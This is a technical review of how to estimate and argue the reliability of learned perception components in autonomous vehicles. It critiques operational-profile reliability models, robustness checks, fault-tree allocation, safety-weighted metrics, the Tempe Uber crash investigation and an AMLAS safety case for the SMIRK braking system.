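A proof for part of a cell adds very little. Both versions of the model allow a conservative estimate of λ_i from the proportion of the cell that the proved region covers. They set λ_i to that proportion, which must be a slip, because the conservative error rate is the uncovered proportion. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so a region with half the cell's radius covers 1/2^784 of the cell, or about one part in 10^236. If inputs are spread evenly over the cell, the proof leaves the bound on the cell's error rate at practically 1.

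### The four steps on a small problem

Dong and colleagues therefore rely mainly on sampling to estimate error rates. They demonstrate their method on a challenge from the railway company Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a unit square and belongs to one of two classes. The classes could stand for red and green traffic lights.

The first step is to partition the unit square into cells. Each cell should have a single correct label, so the cells have to be smaller than the gap between the classes. Yang and colleagues call a data distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. In four image datasets, they found that the smallest distance between images from different classes was 3 to 36 times the radius that researchers normally use for adversarial examples, after setting aside a few duplicate or very noisy images. In the unit square,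 the nearest pair of differently labelled points is 0.004013 apart. Dong and colleagues chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

The second step estimates the probability of each cell, Op_i. Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump over every data point and adds up the bumps to form a surface. The height of the surface at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area of 0.000016, gives Op_i. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data shows how uncertain each value is. The bumps have a width parameter of 0.2, fifty times the side of a cell, so the estimated profile cannot show narrow concentrations of inputs.

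In the third step, the method draws random points from each cell, runs the network on them and counts the errors. Counting errors requires a correct label for the cell. If the labelled data in a cell all have the same label, the method uses that label. If their labels conflict, it sets the cell's error rate to 1. If the cell contains no data, it chooses the label by a vote among the network's own predictions on the random points.

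The last step multiplies and adds the estimates to obtain λ. It also combines their uncertainties into a variance for λ, assuming the estimates are independent, and computes an upper bound on λ at a chosen confidence level.

### Two oddities in the results

Dong and colleagues report results for this problem and for two other synthetic datasets, one sparse and one dense. The last column is calculated here from their published variances.

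| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Estimate of λ | Reported 97.5% bound | Bound if the variance column is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 0.0180 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 |
| Sparse | 0.0800 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 | 0.0156 |
| Dense | 0.0079 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 | 0.0080 |

For the Siemens problem, the variance column contains 0.000004. The bound is the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations. If 0.000004 is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.002 and the bound is 0.0088. The reported bound of 0.004899 follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, and the same is true of the other two rows. The most likely explanation is a wrong column heading, but a reader of a safety case would need to know whether the values are variances or standard deviations.

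The voting rule is a more serious problem. Suppose the network labels every point in an empty cell green when the correct label is red. The vote then treats green as correct, and the cell's recorded error rate is 0 instead of 1. With two classes, a true error rate of 0.9 is recorded as 0.1. The voted label is always the network's most frequent answer in the cell, so the recorded error rate can be too low but never too high.

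Dong and colleagues justify the vote by assuming that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. That is enough to make the majority right when there are two classes, but not always when there are ten. For example, the network could choose the right class for 20% of the points in a cell and one wrong class for 60%. It would do better than guessing, but the vote would pick the wrong class. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong if there are regions where the network performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label such regions once someone has found them.

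The ordinary test errors give some reason to suspect that the method misses errors. If the test points are a fair sample from the operational profile, the test error also estimates λ and should roughly match the method's estimate. On the Siemens problem, the test error is 3.7 times as high. Dong and colleagues attribute the low error rates in the cells to the network's robustness, but robustness cannot explain why two estimates of the same quantity differ. The ratio is almost ten on the sparse dataset and 1.5 on the dense one. We would expect this pattern if the method missed errors in empty cells, although the two datasets also differ in other ways, and wide bumps in the density estimate could shift weight away from the boundary where the errors occur.

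### From a square to images

A grid like this is impossible for images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues instead train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a few numbers and the other reconstructs the image from them. They use 8 numbers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 16 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They estimate the operational profile in this compressed space, reconstruct images from it, and estimate the error rate under random noise in the region around each reconstruction. Since they can check only a sample of these regions, they report a weighted average over the sample.

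The checked regions no longer cover the input space, so the result gives no information about inputs far from the existing data. Dong and colleagues compare the method to enlarging the test set with more cases around each original image.

Compression can also remove details that matter for safety. In a case study with a simulated underwater vehicle, researchers compressed images of 196,608 values to 8 numbers. They reported that the reconstructions kept the essential features of the objects but blurred the less important background. For the shuttle, compression might blur a small, distant pedestrian, so scenes with and without the pedestrian could have almost the same compressed description.

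The image results vary widely:

| Network | Ordinary test error | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2021 version | 0.0235 | 0.0365 |
| MNIST, 2022 version | 0.0235 | 0.000474 |
| MNIST, 2022, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.000177 |
| CIFAR-10, 2021 version | 0.0853 | 0.234 |
| CIFAR-10, 2022 version | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, 2022, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

For the normally trained MNIST networks, which have the same test error, the two versions of the method give estimates that differ by a factor of 77. The later estimate is based on 70,000 regions, the same as the number of images in the whole dataset, including the 60,000 used for training. The network's error rate on the images without added noise is about 0.8%, or 16 times the estimate.

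The weighting may explain much of this. The later version picks data points at random and then weights each by its estimated probability density. But if the data follow the operational profile, common inputs already appear more often among the data points, so weighting by density seems to count their frequency twice. In the shuttle example, if the three conditions occupy equal volumes of the compressed space, double counting would reduce λ from 0.00068 to about 0.00012, because low sun would have almost no weight in the average.

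On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed images, nearly doubles the ordinary test error but cuts the estimate of λ by more than two thirds. Whether the adversarially trained network is more reliable than the ordinary one depends on how much the images in service resemble the noisy images in the check. The noise changes each pixel value by up to 0.1, or about 25 grey levels. In another case study, a wheeled robot had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and for the one-way sign from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues conclude that such a loss may make the component less reliable overall.

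They also tried a formal verifier on one MNIST image and one CIFAR-10 image, using a normally trained and an adversarially trained network for each. The verifier proved none of the four regions safe. Sampling put the error rate below 10^-18 in three of them and at 0.42 in the fourth. The "robustness evidence" in the image experiments therefore consists of statistical estimates, not proofs.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

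The most important assumption is that the data follow the operational profile. Dong and colleagues say this may not hold, because developers usually collect balanced training data so that the network learns every category. A balanced set from the shuttle, with equal numbers of images in all three conditions, would produce the estimate of 0.017, which is 25 times too high. A set collected only in summer could miss low sun almost entirely and give a λ of around 0.0002. The profile also changes over the year. If the share of low sun rises from 1% to 2% in winter, at the expense of clear days, λ rises by 73% without any change to the network.

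Engineers can estimate the profile without labels, so they can use raw recordings from earlier vehicles, reweight them with expert knowledge, and keep updating the estimate in service. This makes the assumption easier to meet, but recordings from a prototype on one campus are still weak evidence about the profile on another.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns groups of language-model agents, treats the profile as uncertain rather than fixed. It uses an imprecise Dirichlet model, which in effect adds a few imaginary observations to the log and considers every way of distributing them among the conditions. Suppose the shuttle's log has 100 independent entries, of which 90 are clear, 9 rainy and 1 in low sun, and the engineers add two imaginary entries. λ then ranges from 0.00067 if both are clear to 0.0016 if both are in low sun. This range reflects the uncertainty in a short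 log better than a single number does, although it doesn't allow for conditions that nobody thought to list.

The minimum distance between classes is also uncertain. It depends on the closest pair in the sample, so more data can reduce it but never increase it. Yang and colleagues note that they measured datasets and cannot determine the underlying distribution. A pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk may differ from the empty road behind them by only a few grey levels, and if a camera recorded both scenes, the minimum distance would fall close to zero. The two classes in the Siemens square also meet near the middle, where inputs are most common, so some cells probably contain both labels even though no two data points with different labels share a cell.

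Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes were r-separated, there would be a classifier that is accurate and astute at radius r. It assigns each input to the class whose examples are nearest, so it stays correct after a change of less than r, because the image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. However, the proof gives no method for training such a network. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports an attempt to use the separation distance to choose the amount of training noise. Accuracy was highest with noise at less than a fifth of that distance on CIFAR-10 and at about twice that distance on two-dimensional data.

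Dong and colleagues also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed within each cell, as if they differed only by random noise. Real differences between nearby images come from lighting, movement and weather, which change many pixels together. The type of noise also affects the result. In *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a normally trained CIFAR-10 network kept the correct class under 62% of uniform perturbations at radius 0.1, but only 44% of Gaussian ones.

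Assuming that the estimates for different cells are independent mainly affects the confidence bound. All the cells share one network and one density estimate, so their errors are probably correlated. With 62,500 cells, perfect correlation could make the standard deviation up to 250 times larger. On the Siemens problem, that would raise the bound from 0.0049 to about 0.0069. For images, Dong and colleagues ignore the uncertainty of the individual density and error estimates, on the grounds that the choice of sampled regions contributes most. Their bounds therefore account for the random sampling in the calculation, but not for the possibility that an assumption is wrong.

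The method's estimate for a medical decision tool with 11 inputs agreed with an estimate from 100,000 ordinary random samples, which supports the calculation itself. Both estimates used the same assumed distribution of inputs, so their agreement is not evidence that the distribution was right.

### Larger regions and more realistic changes

Păsăreanu and colleagues address the coverage problem by building regions around groups of data points instead of single images. They group nearby inputs that share a correct label, then use a verifier to try to prove that the network gives that label throughout the group's region. If the proof fails, they try a weaker property called targeted safety, which rules out one particular wrong label. For instance, a traffic-light classifier might sometimes confuse green with yellow, but provably never mistake red for green within the region.

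They tested this on neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that gives turning advice to unmanned aircraft to prevent collisions. Starting from about 2.7 million inputs with known correct advice, they proved 125 regions fully safe and another 52 safe against specific wrong advice. These networks have only five input variables, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and correct answers were available on a dense grid, whereas camera images have many more variables and no such grid. The count of 177 regions also doesn't measure how much of the operational profile they cover.

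Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a runtime guard that triggers a fail-safe action whenever an input falls outside the proved regions. The failure-rate estimate then no longer has to assume the worst-case error rate for unproved inputs, but the system is available less of the time. If the regions covered 99% of the shuttle's frames, the guard would trigger the fail-safe action every 3.3 seconds on average.

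Geng and colleagues define a region as all inputs that switch a certain set of neurons on or off in the same pattern, however far apart the images are in pixels. These regions are much larger and contain 84% of the MNIST data, but the remaining 16% would still leave a worst-case bound of at least 16%. The patterns also come from the network under test, so somebody has to show that inputs that share a pattern belong to the same class. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes the ideal as a region of any shape that contains every data point of a class.

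Another response is to replace pixel noise with physically meaningful changes. For example, engineers could measure how much the shuttle's camera mount vibrates, rotate each test image by random angles drawn from the measured distribution, and count the errors. By a standard statistical inequality, about 18,400 random angles are enough to estimate the error rate for one image to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists 15 papers on such estimates. Two cover changes like rotation and translation, and most of the others use pixel noise.

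These estimates belong to the study of probabilistic robustness, which asks how likely a random change is to alter the output, instead of whether any change can. Zhao, who co-wrote both versions of the reliability model, argues that this suits safety better, since accidents in ordinary use do not involve an adversary searching for the worst case. The two properties can differ enormously. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 networks, including these two of the same design on CIFAR-10:

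| Training | Test accuracy | Correct under strongest attack | Keeps correct class under random noise, radius 0.03 | Same, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 61.7% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 96.6% |

The normally trained network has no resistance to the attack but handles almost all small random noise. A verifier would report it as unsafe at practically every image, so the share of images reported unsafe would greatly overstate its failure rate in ordinary use.

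The noise scores leave out images that the network already misclassifies without noise. Multiplying each score by the network's test accuracy gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the noise. At radius 0.03, this share is 93% for the normal network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. At radius 0.1, the shares are 58% and 81%. An engineer can't choose between these networks without knowing how much noise the camera produces.

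Zhao also describes averaging local robustness over the operational profile and treats the result as equivalent to Dong and colleagues' reliability measure. But his formula compares the network's output with its own earlier output, not with the true label, so the network that always outputs "dog" would get a perfect score. He lists a complete case study, from local estimates to a claim about a whole system, as an open problem.

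Even an accurate λ counts all misclassifications equally. In the traffic-light version of the Siemens problem, mistaking red for green could cause a collision, while mistaking green for red only causes an unnecessary stop. Dong and colleagues count both for simplicity, but their method can estimate each type separately. Engineers have to work down from the vehicle's hazards to the component, for instance with fault trees, to decide which errors count and what rate of each is tolerable.

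## From system hazards to requirements on perception

Engineers first decide how often the whole system may cause harm. They then work out which combinations of failures would cause that harm, and divide the permitted rate among the components. Dong and colleagues do this for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects objects such as pipelines and power cables.

### Hazard analysis and fault trees

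The underwater vehicle recognises objects with a camera and a learned detector. It must find every object it has to inspect, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from each object and dock safely. To find out how it could fail, Dong and colleagues use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A team of experts applies guide words such as "no", "too late" or "wrong" to each flow in the design. For the data that pass from the detector to the path planner, the team lists misclassification as the cause of a "wrong value". The consequences include erratic navigation and a collision with the object under inspection. The team also records mitigations. One of these, a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, is already a requirement on perception, although it does not yet have a numerical value.

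The number comes from a fault tree, a diagram in which logic gates connect the unwanted event at the top, here the loss of a safe distance, to the basic failures of components at the bottom. An event above an OR gate happens if any of the events directly below it happens, while an event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. For rare, independent failures, an OR gate roughly adds the probabilities and an AND gate multiplies them. In the underwater vehicle's tree, a misclassified object leads to the top event through three intermediate events. Engineers can calculate upwards from known failure rates, or start with a tolerable rate at the top and divide it among the parts. Dong and colleagues expect several rounds of this, with retraining in between if the network misses its target.

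Dong and colleagues show only part of their tree, so this example uses invented figures for the campus shuttle. Suppose the operator tolerates one collision with a person per 100,000 hours of driving, someone is in the shuttle's path twice an hour, and one person in ten would not step aside in time. The shuttle may then fail to stop in at most 0.00001 / (2 × 0.1) = 0.00005 of encounters. If the engineers allot 0.00001 each to the brakes and the planning software, 0.00003 remains for perception, which may therefore fail to report a person in time in at most 3 of every 100,000 encounters.

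The multiplication by one in ten assumes that people who fail to step aside are no harder to detect than anyone else. Wheelchair users may be both slower to move away and rarer in the training images. If so, the true collision rate is higher than the tree predicts.

Carmakers often assign a hazard a category instead of a probability. ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event by its severity, by how often people are exposed to it and by whether the driver can still prevent harm. Together, these ratings determine an integrity level, which sets how rigorous the development has to be. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies this scheme to five weaknesses of perception networks. It rates a failure to detect objects in unfamiliar conditions as potentially fatal, and derives the goal of reliable detection in diverse and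 unseen scenarios. No test can show that a network meets this goal, because the goal specifies neither a rate nor a list of scenarios.

### How much risk to accept

The figure at the top of the tree depends on a risk criterion. Dong and colleagues list four that regulators already use:

| Criterion | What it demands |
|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reduce the remaining risk until the cost and effort of reducing it further become unreasonable |
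| Globally at least equivalent (GALE) | Be at least as safe as comparable existing systems; French law requires this for railways |
| Substantial equivalence | Match a device already on the market; the US regulator requires this for new medical devices |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | Add no significant risk for the population group with the lowest natural death rate |

ALARP does not set a fixed limit on risk. A detector could be as safe as anyone can reasonably make it and still be too dangerous to use, so engineers also need an upper limit. GALE and substantial equivalence provide one, but only if a comparable system exists.

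For many learning systems, Dong and colleagues favour comparing performance with the human average. Researchers on self-driving cars have studied targets from matching human drivers to being a hundred times safer. In the shuttle example, a target a hundred times stricter would reduce perception's share from 3 failures in 100,000 encounters to 3 in 10 million, a larger change to the requirement than most refinements lower down the tree would make.

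The underwater vehicle would have to work as safely as human divers and the operators of remotely controlled robots. Dong and colleagues warn that a lack of safety data on these people could prevent the comparison, and urge the industry to start collecting it. Their method shows how to divide a safety target, but nobody yet has the data to set one for this vehicle.

### Errors per frame and failures per encounter

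The fault tree gives perception an allowance per encounter, but developers usually test detectors on individual images. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses people in 7% of frames, and the shuttle brakes too late only if the detector misses a person in all of the last five frames before the braking point. If the misses are independent, the probability of five in a row is 0.07⁵, or 0.0000017, which is well within the allowance of 0.00003.

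But misses can cluster, as they do in lasting glare. If the detector misses the same 7% of people in every frame and never misses anyone else, the probability of five misses in a row is 7%, more than 2,000 times the allowance. A test report that gives only the error rate per image would be the same whether or not the misses cluster.

*The missing link* proposes an argument to connect claims about the safety of the whole system with claims about the performance of its perception components. It notes that the template of Bloomfield and colleagues contains a sample claim about crashes per million miles and another about a detector that recognises traffic lights in 87% of images. The template does not explain how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

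The proposed argument starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides it among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving scenario with a sequence of perception errors that would cause dangerous behaviour in it. For example, a car is waiting to turn left, and its detector misses an oncoming vehicle for several frames. The limits for all patterns, plus an allowance for patterns that nobody has identified, must add up to no more than the total. For each pattern,

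crash probability = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate.

Exposure is how often the scenario occurs. The misperception rate is how often the sequence of errors occurs in that scenario, and the crash rate is how often a crash then follows. Engineers break down the misperception rate by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowding, and then relate it to the error rate per frame. Retraining the network normally changes only the per-frame rates, so most of the argument still holds afterward.

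### A stopped car ahead

*The missing link* works through one pattern, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. A learned detector processes ten frames per second, each a lidar scan (laser distance measurements). Its output goes to a tracker, which keeps a record of objects between frames and loses a vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. Physical calculations and simulation showed that, in the worst case, a 0.48-second interruption in braking leads to a crash. An interruption that long takes five more missed frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The car's approach lasts at most 55 frames.

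The researchers measured the miss rate on images of vehicles ahead, added a margin for sampling error, and calculated the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper limit on 14 or more misses | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |

Weighting these limits by how often each kind of scene occurs gives a misperception rate of about 0.0001. The researchers assume that every such sequence ends in a crash and that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres. The result is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which allows about one crash every 5,000 km.

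The detector missed fewer vehicles in crowded scenes, but these scenes contribute almost 90% of the misperception rate because the sample contains only 67 crowded frames. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured miss rate, the limit of 0.00206 would fall to about 0.000003. Engineers can thus use the argument to see where more test data would help most. The sample is also too small for the approximation behind the margin. An exact calculation for three misses in 67 frames gives an upper limit of about 15% instead of 11%, which would raise the combined misperception rate roughly sixteenfold.

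All these figures assume that misses are independent. *The missing link* accepts this assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once is likely to keep missing it. If one stopped vehicle in a thousand were of a kind the detector always missed, those vehicles alone would give a misperception rate of 0.001, ten times the calculated total.

The allowance for unidentified patterns is also weak. *The missing link* suggests a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6% for everything else. But those crashes involved human drivers, and a learned detector may fail in situations that people handle easily. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) has since used the same template and limits of nine and five frames for a camera-based detector.

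### Metrics that weight errors by danger

Standard detection scores count a missed cyclist in front of the car the same as a missed cyclist on the far side of a fence. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) weights each object by its distance, by whether its path crosses the vehicle's, and by the time left before a collision. It tested these weights on nine detectors. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains that each factor is scored from 0 to 1 and that the object's weight is a weighted sum of these scores. Safety-weighted recall is the total weight of the real objects a detector finds divided by the total weight of all real objects, whereas ordinary recall counts every object equally.

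Suppose the shuttle's camera image shows one person about to cross, with a safety weight of 0.9, and three people behind a fence, with weights of 0.1 each. A detector that misses only the person about to cross has a recall of 75% but a safety-weighted recall of 25%. If forty people stand behind the fence instead of three, the weighted recall rises to 82%, although the detector still misses the person about to cross. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) avoids this problem by reporting recall separately for each level of collision risk. In both scenes, recall for objects that pose an imminent risk would be zero.

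*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares each object's distance with the distance the vehicle needs to stay safe, and accounts for whether a collision would be head-on, rear-end, side-on or diagonal. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also scores false detections. In one recording, a tracker reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. A false detection like this could make the shuttle brake hard unnecessarily.

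These weights reflect a judgement about danger, so they need to be checked against how vehicles behave. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests its metric against the collision rate in a closed-loop simulation, in which the vehicle's reactions affect what it sees next. The metric penalises errors such as a predicted box that does not cover the near side of an obstacle. A box that falls equally short on the far side would have the same overlap score but be much less dangerous.

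### Following an error through to the vehicle

In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues tested the effect of perception errors. They connected the open-source driving software Apollo to a simulator and replaced Apollo's perception system with the true positions of other road users, to which they added deliberate errors. They ran each experiment at least 30 times.

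In one scenario, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while the simulated perception failed to detect that vehicle for random periods. Collisions fell as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates made no further difference. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if every gap was short. A requirement on the longest gap would therefore have been more useful here than one on the average miss rate.

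In scenarios with a pedestrian, errors in the reported position had little effect on safety, even when their standard deviation was 12% of the distance. When the pedestrian stood in the road, Apollo failed even with perfect perception. Piazzoni and colleagues attributed this failure to a weakness in the decision-making software, which no requirement on perception could have corrected.

Another test kept detection perfect in every frame but randomly erased the software's record of having seen the pedestrian before. As the probability of erasure approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. The software handled short interruptions easily when a vehicle was straight ahead, but they were dangerous when somebody was about to cross the car's path. These results come from one version of one driving system and from artificial errors, so the 75%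 threshold is not a general rule. They show that the same error can be harmless in one scenario and dangerous in another.

Such an analysis needs to treat late detection as a separate case, because a model that counts only detections and misses would leave out the effect of detecting a hazard late. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) includes late detection in a probability model of accidents at intersections. One set of its experiments assumes that detecting a hazard late doubles the failure rate of the driving software.

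A proof about a small region of inputs can also support a claim about the vehicle. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) compute the range of a network's estimates over such a region, then calculate every state the controlled vehicle could reach with estimates in that range and check that none is unsafe. Suppose the shuttle aims to stop 2 metres before a person. If its distance estimate can be wrong by at most half a metre, it stops between 1.5 and 2.5 metres away. An error of more than 2 metres could lead to contact, so the distance estimate must be accurate to within 2 metres.

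Wang and colleagues assume that the network's estimate is exactly right when nothing disturbs the input. They demonstrate the two steps on separate examples, and the first step uses a small network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. The method therefore connects point-level safety to vehicle behaviour only in principle.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 45 mph with a human operator behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what the software computed:

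| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
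| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and earlier positions. Whenever the woman's class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

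When the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid hard braking after false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision within the software's braking limits, so the software only began a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert. The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

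By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph under those braking limits. It was about 48 metres from the point of impact when the software first classified the woman as a bicycle. A correct prediction of her path at that moment would have left just enough room to stop, provided braking began within about 0.3 seconds.

The NTSB gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference. The perception failure was therefore one of several, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash or reduce its severity.

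The crash also shows how a requirement can miss the hazard. The system would have succeeded by a metric that counted detections, because the sensors detected the woman early and the system kept tracking an object until the impact. The missing requirement was that the software predict a crossing person's path early enough for the car to stop, which depends on the detector, tracker and path predictor together. The hazard was well known. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, but the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing there.

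Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, to account for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

### End-to-end driving networks

Investigators could trace the error in Tempe because the software produced a class and a predicted path for each object. End-to-end driving networks turn sensor data into a planned path or driving commands, and developers train all parts of the network together. Such a network does not need to output a list of objects, so engineers may have no output from which to measure how often it misses a pedestrian. Some designs still produce a list as an intermediate output, but a correct list does not prove that the network used it to plan the path.

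The evidence for these networks is still mostly empirical. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most public papers report better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees, and formal verification is much less developed than benchmarking.

One answer is to state requirements on the vehicle's actions. *UniSTPA* (2025) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions, such as braking too late or accelerating at the wrong time. *UniSTPA* then looks for the causes of these actions throughout development and use. For example, training may reward fast cruising so strongly that the network merges dangerously from a ramp. The resulting requirement concerns the training objective, which an analysis limited to perception errors would not examine. Requirements on actions are harder to test because engineers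 need to observe complete manoeuvres rather than count errors in labelled images.

Researchers are also adapting the safety case and its test evidence. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops reusable arguments for vision-language-action models, which combine camera input, language and driving in a single network. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) proposes organising test evidence by risk and by the situations it covers, rather than relying on an overall average. Its protocol applies to perception modules now and, in principle, to larger driving models.

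According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, practical systems will probably also need a safety envelope, a separate mechanism that checks or restricts the path the network proposes. This gives engineers a place to state requirements again, but the envelope still depends on perception, because it needs a person's location to stop the car from hitting them. If that location comes from another learned detector, engineers need to derive a tolerable failure rate for that detector too.

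## How a safety case for a learned component is built

Engineers who have a tolerable failure rate for a detector must then argue that the trained network meets it. Hawkins and colleagues organise this argument in AMLAS, the University of York's six-stage method for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. Engineers work through the stages alongside development and return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem. The stages require 34 artefacts in total, including documents, datasets, test results and the model itself.

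Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of a particular system. Engineers fill in the blanks and attach their evidence, and the completed diagrams form the safety case for the component.

| Stage | Main claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment | Descriptions of the system, the environment and the component |
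| 2. Requirements | The model meets those requirements, restated in measurable form | Reviews or simulations that check the restated requirements |
| 3. Data | The data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient | Data requirements, a collection log and checks on the data |
| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | A development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each ML safety requirement | Independent tests, formal proofs or both |
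| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the system | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour |

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They believe it is the first full application of AMLAS by people who did not invent it. The code, the images and the safety case are all public, so outsiders can compare the argument with the numbers.

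SMIRK combines a radar and a camera. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an out-of-distribution filter checks whether the object resembles those in the training images. Simple rules then reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes with full force.

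### Scoping

The scoping pattern has one top goal, the claim in the first row of the table. Context symbols beside it record the environment, the system's architecture and the component's role. A strategy splits the argument into development (stages 2 to 5) and deployment (stage 6). The pattern contains an assumption that the system's hazard analysis produced the right requirements. Hawkins and colleagues leave justifying that assumption to the safety case for the whole system.

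Borg and colleagues kept SMIRK's operational design domain very small because they wanted to finish a complete safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The system requirement is that SMIRK starts emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard workshop found two ways SMIRK could violate this requirement. It may miss a pedestrian, which can easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something else ("ghost braking"), which can also be fatal and leaves the driver no chance to react.

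These ratings affect the rest of the case because they make it seem reasonable to miss a few more pedestrians in exchange for less ghost braking. They also depend on the assumption that the driver is attentive. Hawkins and colleagues warn that people can rely too heavily on automation and ask engineers to allow for this when they allocate requirements. In the published SMIRK ratings, the only comment on the driver's role is that the driver can brake.

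### Requirements

In the second stage, engineers translate the allocated requirements into measurable requirements for the model. One branch of the pattern covers whether the translation is valid, and another covers whether the model meets those measurable requirements. The second branch divides into performance (numerical limits) and robustness (the variations, such as lighting and pose, over which performance must hold).

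SMIRK has six performance requirements for its perception component:

- It identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres, or one in 1,000 images.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.
- It locates pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.
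- It processes at least ten images per second.

The component must also meet four robustness requirements. It must perform in every situation in the operational design domain and identify pedestrians in any upright pose, whatever their size or appearance. The requirements do not cover people who are sitting or lying on the road.

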